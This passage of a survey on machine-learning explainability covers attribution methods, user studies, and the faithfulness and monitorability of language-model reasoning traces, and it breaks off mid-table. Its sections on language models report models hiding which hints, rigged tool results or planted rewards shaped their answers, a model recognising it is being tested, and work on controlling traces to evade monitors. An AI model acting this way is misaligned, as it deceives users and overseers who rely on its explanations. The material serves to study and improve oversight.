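Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Suppose a loan model has two features that carry almost the same information, such as salary and total income. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on salary, and another an equally accurate model that relies on total income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs, and one that stays the same has to be wrong about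 one of the models or leave the two features unranked. The paper proposes DASH, a method that uses an ensemble of models to get a more stable result, but the resulting explanation no longer describes only the model that turned down a loan applicant.

Attributions also depend on a baseline, the input or set of inputs that the method compares with the user's own. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP's attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the user's value and the baseline average. Suppose a loan model adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $60,000. Her income contributes +20 points if the baseline is all applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, but −20 if it is successful applicants, who earn $70,000 on average. Both figures are correct, but a chart that doesn't name the baseline could lead her to conclude either that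 her income helped her application or that it hurt it.

Images have no obvious average to compare with. Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, moves from a baseline image to the real one in small steps and adds up the effect of each pixel along the way. The baseline is often an all-black image. The formula multiplies each pixel's effect by its difference from the baseline, so with this baseline a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if the network recognised a black cat by its fur.

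### When methods disagree

A data scientist who doubts one explanation may try a second method, which often gives a different answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods gave conflicting explanations. One had seen a bankruptcy count as a reason to refuse a loan under one method and as a reason to approve it under another.

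Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One measure was the share of top features that two methods ranked in the same position. For a neural network that sorted news by topic, this share was below 10% among the top 11 words for most pairs of methods. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features, and was at least as great for neural networks as for simpler models. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because the researchers used samples large enough for the explanations to stabilize.

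LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings of image patches. Integrated Gradients and another method, SmoothGrad, produced almost unrelated rankings of individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and SmoothGrad averages this over many noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's current value. If an applicant has no debt, the gradient for debt can be large because new debt would hurt her score, but Gradient × Input is zero because debt contributes nothing to her current score. On the data about defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient disagreed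 strongly with Gradient × Input. A user who knew which quantity she wanted could resolve such a conflict. But when Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with these methods, in 86% of responses about resolving the conflict, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more. This may well make the model easier to approximate, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that their explanations are faithful to the model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods which satisfy the usual mathematical requirements tend to produce similar attributions. Two such methods may therefore agree because they share assumptions, even if those assumptions don't suit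 the user's question.

A model's owner can also exploit how LIME and SHAP work. Both test a model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a biased model that behaves harmlessly on the artificial inputs, so the explanations hide the bias. In the paper's tests, models that judged real people entirely by race produced explanations in which race did not appear important. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. The attack makes explanations weaker evidence when the company that supplies them has something to hide, but it requires deliberate effort, so it is no reason to suspect every explanation.

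### What an attribution cannot reveal about changes

Even in a simple model, a feature can have a positive attribution when increasing it would lower the output. People often read a positive attribution as a sign that more of the feature would raise the output. Suppose a loan model subtracts 1 point for every $1,000 of debt. If an applicant owes $10,000 less than average, SHAP gives her debt an attribution of +10, but borrowing more would still lower her score. For a linear model, she could work out the effect of borrowing more from the attribution and the average, but for a neural network there may be no way to do so.

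Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each feature receives the attribution it would have had on its own.

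A model with one feature shows why the proof works. Suppose a network gives a 50% chance of approval at the baseline income of $30,000 and 70% at the applicant's income of $60,000. Any complete method must give income an attribution of +0.2, because there is no other feature to share the difference. But the chance might rise steadily with income, or it might peak at 80% at $50,000 and be falling by $60,000. The attribution is +0.2 in both cases, even though earning more would help the applicant in the first and hurt her in the second.

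Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a flexible enough class of models, including neural networks of moderate size, always contains such pairs. For any behaviour near the user's input and any attribution, some model has both. They express the result in terms of a test that uses an attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. The test's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting one that is absent. For a complete and linear method,

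sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it does equally well.

The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on the models people train in practice. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, did much better than chance on some of the five tabular datasets, though not reliably. On the three image datasets, every method was close to chance.

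SHAP's supporters can fairly reply that Shapley values divide up the difference between one output and an average, and were never meant to measure what happens when a feature changes. The theorem doesn't show that they divide it badly. The theorem also has exceptions. Attributions do reveal how a linear model behaves, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* more modestly treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other ways of testing a model. Attributions therefore have a legitimate but narrow use, which is to point to features that deserve investigation, such as a watermark that an X-ray classifier seems to rely on. Someone then has to test whether the classifier does rely on it.

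The most reliable test is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten features for sensitivity to a 5% change, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected, provided the model's output does not change too abruptly. This is the Intelligibility Toolkit's What If question on a large scale. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would get her approved needs far fewer runs, because she can specify the change.

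### How data scientists misread the charts

Even a sound attribution helps only if people understand it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this with 11 data scientists, who should find these tools easier than most people do. The researchers gave them a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts from either SHAP or InterpretML. They had built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

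Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of suspicion. Only four noticed the problem with age. One saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

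Kaur and colleagues surveyed another 197 data scientists and asked what the axes of the charts meant. Only 5.6% accurately described the score in explanations of single predictions, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many took it for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. Some participants saw altered charts that presented the least important features as the most important. They noticed that something was odd, since they had less confidence in the model than participants who saw the real charts, but they rated it just as ready for use.

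Participants who used InterpretML's additive model read its charts more accurately than participants who used SHAP read theirs, and they reported less mental effort. The additive model was also about as accurate (90.7%) as the ensemble that SHAP explained (90.4%). Replacing the complex model was better than explaining it, at least for a table of ordinary facts about people.

Neither part of the 2020 study included a group without explanations. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added one in an experiment with 119 practitioners, who answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model:

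| Tool | Correct answers | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| InterpretML charts | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 |

People without explanation tools read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, while those with tools tended to settle for the first plausible answer. The researchers had expected the dashboard and the What-If Tool to encourage more careful thought because they let users change inputs and explore counterfactuals, but these tools required more effort than the plain charts and didn't improve accuracy. The questions may account for part of the gap, since each included a wrong answer designed to look right to someone who glanced at the charts. Even so, the experiment shows that having a chart can lead people to stop investigating.

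End users have less training than these participants, and in the 2020 survey people with less experience of machine learning read the charts less accurately and were more willing to deploy the model. A standard SHAP chart is therefore unlikely to work for the general public without major redesign. But end users don't have to find faults in a dataset, and they may know the subject well. When Ribeiro and colleagues showed people without machine-learning expertise a few highlighted words from two text classifiers, most could tell which classifier would work better on new documents, because they recognised words that had nothing to do with the topic. They didn't have to read a chart axis, and they could use what they already knew.

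## What language-model assistants offer as explanations, and how faithful it is

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly explain their answers in ordinary language, so users can read an explanation without learning how to read a chart. But a written explanation need not match anything the model computed, so its faithfulness is harder to guarantee than that of a LIME explanation, which is at least fitted to the model's outputs.

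A user may see several kinds of information alongside an answer:

| What the user sees | Where it comes from | What it can reliably report |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | The model writes it with the answer or afterwards | Facts and steps that the user can check |
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it before the answer | Written working that the answer could draw on |
| Summary of the trace | Usually another model condenses the trace | The main steps of the trace |
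| Cited sources | Search software finds pages, and the model links to them | Where the user can check a claim |
| Stated confidence | The model writes a figure or a phrase such as "fairly sure" | How often such answers are right, if someone has measured it |
| Log of actions | Software around the model records each command and its result | What the assistant did |

When a user asks why an assistant gave an answer, the model generates a reply from the conversation so far, as it generates any other text. It can do this without drawing on the computation that produced the answer, and it could usually write a fluent argument for the opposite answer.

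A reasoning trace is closer to the computation. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Later steps can therefore use results already in the trace, much as a person doing long division uses the figures already on the paper. But the network also does a great deal of computation between one piece and the next, and none of it appears in the trace. A trace can therefore be correct in every line and still omit the factor that decided the answer.

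Most users see only a summary of a model's reasoning trace. OpenAI has shown summaries instead of full traces since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Anthropic displayed the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but in May it began using a smaller model to summarise Claude 4's longer traces. Google also switched to summaries for Gemini that month. One reason is that competitors can train their own models on full traces, a form of distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues that protecting exact traces also matters for cybersecurity, and lists resistance to "reasoning extraction" among its measures of progress. Summarising adds another step at which details can be lost.

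A citation lets the user check a claim, but it doesn't show that the model got the claim from the cited page. The model may have learned the fact in training and linked to a page that happens to mention it, or to one that doesn't support it. Some systems have software copy the quoted passage from the document. This guarantees that the passage exists, but the user still has to judge whether it supports the answer.

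Stated confidence is also text that the model generates. Even if it is well calibrated, it may not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones, since a model that is right on 80% of questions could attach "80% sure" to every answer.

A log of actions differs from the other kinds of explanation because the model doesn't write it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result, so the user would have wrongly believed that the answer came from the tool. A log would have shown the discrepancy, but not why Claude ignored the result.

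### Testing a trace with a planted hint

Researchers can't compare a trace with a complete, readable record of the network's computation, because no such record exists. What they can do is plant one influence themselves and check whether the trace reveals it. A typical test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
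3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to C.
4. Count how many of the traces for those questions acknowledge the hint.

Models sometimes change their answers from one run to the next without any hint, so the count of switches to the hinted answer needs a correction. Suppose that on 1,000 questions with four options, the model switches to the hinted answer 200 times and to each of the other two options 20 times. About 20 of the 200 switches would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 180 that the hint caused. If the model acknowledges the hint in 45 traces, the faithfulness score is 45/180, or 25%.

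This kind of test goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 solved examples before each question, and reordered the options so that the right answer in the examples was always "(A)". The models tended to follow the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern, and only one mentioned it. The others presented the answer as if it were based on the content of the question.

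Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that their developers had trained to reason before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.

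In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for correct final answers improved faithfulness at first, but scores levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that even the early improvement depends strongly on the training data, including how diverse it is.

Newer models can still leave out what influenced them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and in some runs added to its instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Claude always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers call this behaviour brittle, and a single artificial prompt can't show how often such omissions happen in ordinary use.

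*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, develops a broader set of tests. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect particular aspects of a model's behaviour, in this case by reading its trace. It is a weaker requirement than full faithfulness, because a trace can omit a great deal and still reveal the misbehaviour the observer is looking for. The paper finds that frontier models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer traces typically make them more so. This need not conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that unfaithful traces were longer. A model given more room to reason may write down more of its reasoning, while a model that justifies a hinted answer on other grounds may need extra words to do so.

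A score of 25% does not mean that three quarters of a trace is false. A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything down. But if it can't do a ten-step calculation without writing, the intermediate results have to appear in the trace. Hint tests therefore measure faithfulness where omission is easiest. Still, users often give this sort of hint unintentionally. Someone who writes "I think this rash is eczema, what do you think?" would want to know if the assistant agreed mainly because of that guess, which a trace is likely to omit.

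### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Researchers can also judge an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability, which is how much it helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. This test resembles the Intelligibility Toolkit's What If question, except that the user predicts the output and the researchers run the model to check.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their 28 participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning, and others were justifications GPT-4 wrote after answering.

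The researchers made the follow-up questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one set, and the other four sets each made a specific kind of change, such as replacing "a car" with "a sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun it. People predicted the following shares of GPT-4's answers correctly:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
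| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, participants made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 (100 for each type), which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may have come from seeing each question a second time, but the explanations probably made people feel they understood GPT-4 much better than they did.

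Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and the models gained far more from explanations than people did. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Justifications written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. Part of the gain may come from the models guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on questions with added facts, worse than chance, presumably because it could decline to answer. The models matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so their gains are poor evidence of how explanations affect human users.

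Participants' comments partly explain the small and uneven gains. Explanations helped when they contained a fact or rule that also applied to the follow-up. One participant read that a national programme provides free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch at school. A participant who read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" couldn't predict GPT-4's answer when the follow-up changed a condition. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one participant predicted that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger. In such cases, people sometimes abandoned a correct prediction.

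Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate the problem of changed conditions with an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain to send quickly to a cardiologist. The clinic first uses a simple score:

score = 1.0 (abnormal heart tracing) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

A clinic sends any patient who scores 2 or more straight to the cardiologist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal heart tracing scores 1.5, and a raised level of troponin, a protein that enters the blood when the heart is damaged, brings the total to 2.5. Anyone can see that a normal troponin result would have left the patient below the threshold. The clinic then switches to a chatbot, which recommends sending the patient to the cardiologist and gives sensible reasons. When a doctor asks what would happen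 if only the troponin result changed, it replies that "it depends on the overall picture".

The doctor could change the result and run the chatbot again. That would give her an answer for this patient, but the answer might vary between runs and wouldn't give her a rule for the next patient. Pafla and colleagues want designers to reserve the word "explainable" for systems that let people test and correct behaviour in this way. Their criticism applies to open-ended chat. An assistant that filled in the clinic's score and let staff edit each entry would largely avoid it.

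### Why an unfaithful explanation can still be useful

An explanation can omit the cause of an answer and still help people predict other answers. Suppose a tenant writes, "I think my lease lets me leave early. Does it?" The assistant says yes and explains that clause 7 allows the tenant to leave with 30 days' notice. But the clause is ambiguous, and the assistant would have said no if the tenant hadn't expressed an opinion. The explanation is then unfaithful, because it leaves out the remark that changed the answer. It still helps the tenant predict the answer to "Could I leave with 10 days' notice?", since the assistant will probably apply clause 7 again. It would mislead her about "My landlord says I can't leave early. Can I?", because that question involves the same clause but suggests the opposite answer.

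Hint tests use changes like the landlord's remark, while Hong and Roth mostly used changes like the shorter notice period, so Hong and Roth's results are compatible with those of Turpin and Chen. But the gain for human participants was too small to support a firm conclusion. Explanations can also help people predict a model's answers without revealing anything about the model. Someone who learns from an explanation how school lunches work can better predict the correct answer to a related question, which a good model will usually give.

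The same distinction matters for attempts to train models to write better traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. It made traces and outputs more consistent in every setting they tested, and improved predictions of unsafe responses. This is useful to anyone who monitors a model. But whenever the tenant's assistant answers "yes", it could write a trace that discusses clause 7 and leads to "yes". Such a trace would be highly informative about the output, even if the tenant's opinion had shaped both.

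### Reasoning that stays inside the network

A trace reveals most when the model can't solve the problem without writing, and newer models can solve more problems without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes. One is better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately, reason better without a trace. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" network, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes a word.

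The OpenAI study also measured controllability, a model's ability to change how its trace reads when instructed, which might let it hide its reasoning from an observer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Some wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply but still did not correct it.

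In the March tests, reinforcement learning reduced controllability, by more than a factor of ten in one small model. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can each increase it. The effect evidently depends on how developers do the training, so the low scores in March don't guarantee that later models will score low. OpenAI describes both of its measures as imperfect proxies, but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

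The change is already visible in released models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These models are also better at most tasks, so a user may get more accurate answers with less informative traces. The user can't tell whether a short trace means that the question was easy or that the model did most of its reasoning internally.

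*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, warned that reasoning traces might be a fragile source of information and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Users can't easily check whether developers do so. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies publish four indicators for their models, including how faithful the traces are. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

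### Turning internal activity into text

If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, researchers can try to read it from the model's activations. These are long lists of numbers that represent information inside the network and change as it processes each word. *LatentQA* describes a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Training it requires examples of activations paired with suitable answers, which are hard to collect because nobody knows everything an activation represents.

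Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids the need for such answers. It uses three copies of the same language model and works as follows:

1. The first copy reads some text, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The second copy receives the activation and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
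4. Training rewards the second and third copies for making the reconstruction closer to the original.

If the description left out most of what the activation contained, the third copy couldn't reconstruct it well. The researchers measure this with the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. After preliminary training on summaries of text, the second and third copies start at about 0.3 to 0.4 and finish at 0.6 to 0.8.

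A description can get a high score without being true, so the researchers checked the descriptions in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit" before Claude had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the third copy turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so at least part of the description had identified something that affected the output.

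The method also helped with the rigged code tool. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and had then relied on its own result. A separate technique that traces influences through the network supported this account. A log of actions would not show this, and Claude's reply to the user did not reveal it.

Descriptions can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, there were signs that Claude recognised it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In another experiment, an automated investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them.

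The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements. When the input was about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a particular set of records that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training did not make such errors rarer. A likely reason is that a false detail on the right theme can still help the third copy reconstruct the activation. Statements were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. But the researchers could establish this only for statements about the input, which they could compare with the text. They had no equivalent way to check statements about the model's reasoning.

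Other readouts have similar trouble with noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that lists concepts represented in a network's inner layers, which they improved partly by filtering out spurious results. Lindsey reports in a December 2026 update that turning activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

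Autoencoders are also impractical to run on every word of a long conversation, because they write hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation they describe. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models, along with a public demonstration. Users of a commercial assistant can't apply them to their own conversations, because they have no access to the assistant's activations.

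## Correcting a classifier through its explanation

When a spam filter mislabels a message, the user can usually correct the label but not the reason for it. A teacher might know that "prize" is harmless in messages from her school, but relabelling a message only adds one training example, and the learning algorithm may respond by changing the weight of some other word. Explanatory debugging lets her correct the reason too, by editing the system's explanation.

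Users can correct a classifier through its explanation only if editing the explanation also changes the model. Editing a language model's argument for an answer would not change the network. A naive Bayes classifier is more suitable because it stores a probability for each word, which a program can both display and change.

### How people explain a correction

Before building anything, Kulesza and colleagues studied how people would correct a program if no software restricted what they could express. For their 2010 paper, they gave nine students printed transcripts of people fixing errors in spreadsheets. Each segment had one of four labels, such as "Seeking Information". Social scientists spend many hours labelling transcripts this way to analyse them. The researchers told the students that a computer had chosen the labels, but a researcher had chosen them and the team had then changed 30%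 at random. The students corrected the labels and explained their reasons.

Many of these reasons were more complex than a single word. The students cited whole segments and phrases such as "why does". They also cited relationships 44 times, such as one segment continuing another. A learning algorithm can't consider every possible phrase and relationship without adding a huge number of irrelevant features, but a user can help by naming the few that matter.

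The students assumed the computer's method was much simpler. Almost all thought it looked for single keywords, and none thought the absence of a word could matter. They then saw transcripts with explanations, which gave two reasons for each label and two reasons against each alternative. Afterwards, seven of the nine thought the order of words or segments mattered, and five thought the computer combined words. Explanations can therefore change a mental model within 20 minutes. But no program had labelled these transcripts, so the study could not show whether explanations make mental models more accurate.

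The team next built AutoCoder, a working program that learned to label transcripts from the user's own labels. It listed the features that most influenced each prediction, and users could delete a feature or highlight words to add a new one. The researchers tested four versions with 74 people. The first had only these functions. The second added detail about the program's logic, including the effect of absent words and the number of segments that each rule could affect. The third instead added detail about its output, with a pie chart of its confidence and a bar showing how often it used each label. The fourth included both kinds of detail.

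The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For "Seeking Information", precision is the share of segments given that label that belong in the category, and recall is the share of segments in the category that receive the label.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, F1 is 0.72. A perfect classifier scores 1.

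For each participant, the researchers compared a classifier that used only the person's labels with one that also used the person's explanations. The explanations improved F1 significantly only in the version with extra detail about output. F1 rose by an average of 18% in that version, but individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. In the other three versions, many corrections made the classifier worse. The full version added information about logic to everything in the successful version, but this did not help people make better corrections and may have confused them.

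The confidence chart also had the unwanted effect of swaying participants' decisions. One remarked, "If I was undecided, the pie would help me decide", and another felt obliged to agree with the program. Participants were supposed to teach AutoCoder the right labels, but if they accepted its predictions whenever they were unsure, they would confirm some of its mistakes.

### The difficulty of choosing a word

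Deciding what to change can be harder than making the change. This was the main problem for users of an email sorter that *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) first described and *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) analysed more fully. The sorter borrows an idea from the Whyline, a tool for debugging ordinary software that lets a programmer select an output, ask why it occurred, and see the lines of code behind it. A learned classifier has no code of this kind, so the sorter shows a chart that the user can edit.

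Suppose a message about computer systems is in the Resumes folder. The user asks, "Why won't this message be filed to Systems?" and sees two bars for each word, one for each folder. A bar's height shows how likely a message in that folder is to contain the word, on a scale from "Forbidden" to "Required". If the two bars for "please" are the same height but the word rarely appears in messages about systems, the user can drag its Systems bar down. The sorter immediately recalculates its predictions for the whole inbox and highlights any that have changed.

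The messages contained about 6,000 different words, so changing the weight of one could have almost no visible effect. The designers therefore had the sorter also treat the current message as a new training example for the folder the user wanted. They had learned from an earlier system that combined the user's weight for a word with its own, which frustrated users because the system appeared to disobey them.

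Twenty-two students without a computer-science background tried the sorter in pairs, which encouraged them to think aloud. They had 40 minutes to file 50 messages from the energy company Enron into five folders in a way that would improve later predictions. On average, each pair filed 16 messages and met 29 barriers, or points where they were stuck, unsure or surprised.

Participants had little trouble understanding the bars. The most common barrier, at 40% of the total, was choosing which word or message to adjust. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn, and objected to each because it could equally belong in another folder. About a fifth of these barriers led straight to another of the same kind. Participants who were less confident with computers at the start ran into more barriers.

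Another 28% of barriers concerned the effects of a change on other messages. Many arose because one folder had grown much larger than the rest. A pair that concentrated on the Systems folder would give the classifier many examples of that folder and few of the others. The classifier then fitted the small folders too closely to their few messages and judged almost any new message unlikely to belong there, so a valid correction could send dozens of messages to the wrong folder.

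Participants most often wanted concrete advice on how to fix the sorter, such as which weights to change and by how much, which made up 42% of their requests for information. The study can't show whether their corrections improved the sorter, because the mail belonged to strangers and had no objectively right folder. Participants rated their own success at a median of 3 out of 5.

### Soundness and completeness

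A chart of 6,000 words is an obvious candidate for simplification. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes simplifications that make an explanation less complete from those that make it less sound, or less faithful to the model. Showing only ten of the 6,000 words makes the explanation less complete, but what remains is still true. Describing a vote among 100 decision trees as if it were one tree makes an explanation less sound.

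To see which mattered more, the researchers built a music recommender. It found the 15 people among 200,000 listeners whose taste in artists was closest to the participant's, collected other artists they played and used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people listened to up to eight recommendations and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. They had paper explanations in one of four versions:

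| Soundness | Completeness | How it explained the choice of song | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees, with an overview of the whole process | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree, without the overview | Mostly low scores |
| High | Low | A sample of the real trees, without the overview | Some of the worst scores |
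| Low | High | A rule with a single feature, with the overview | Second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust in the explanations |

Completeness seemed to help, although the researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. People with highly complete explanations named more of the features that the recommender used (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 compared with 6.3). Explanations that were sound but incomplete worked badly, perhaps because people concentrated on the complicated trees and had no overview to connect them to.

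Each version had only four or five participants, so a few unusually able people could have produced these patterns. The trust ratings measured only whether participants believed the explanations, not whether they trusted the recommendations. In every version, all participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its features.

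Whether people who understand a system better are also better at correcting it is a separate question. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use AuPair, an adjustable internet radio service, over five days. About half got 15 extra minutes of teaching on how it chose songs, and they understood it better than the others on both the first and fifth days.

However, people who understood AuPair better at the end were not significantly more satisfied with its playlists or more likely to think their adjustments had been worth the effort. People whose understanding improved more over the five days were more likely to think the effort worthwhile, but this improvement explained only 7% of the variation between people. The 2015 EluciDebug paper overstates the result when it cites the study as showing a correlation between the quality of a user's mental model and the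 ability to control the system. The study's result concerned changes in mental models, and participants rated the outcome themselves.

The untaught group's understanding did not improve significantly over the five days, but their confidence in it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the taught group's final 5.3. Familiarity with a system can evidently make people feel that they understand it even when they have learned little about how it works.

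### The principles behind EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues turned the lessons of these studies into seven principles and built EluciDebug to follow them:

| Principle | Reason | What EluciDebug does |
|---|---|---|
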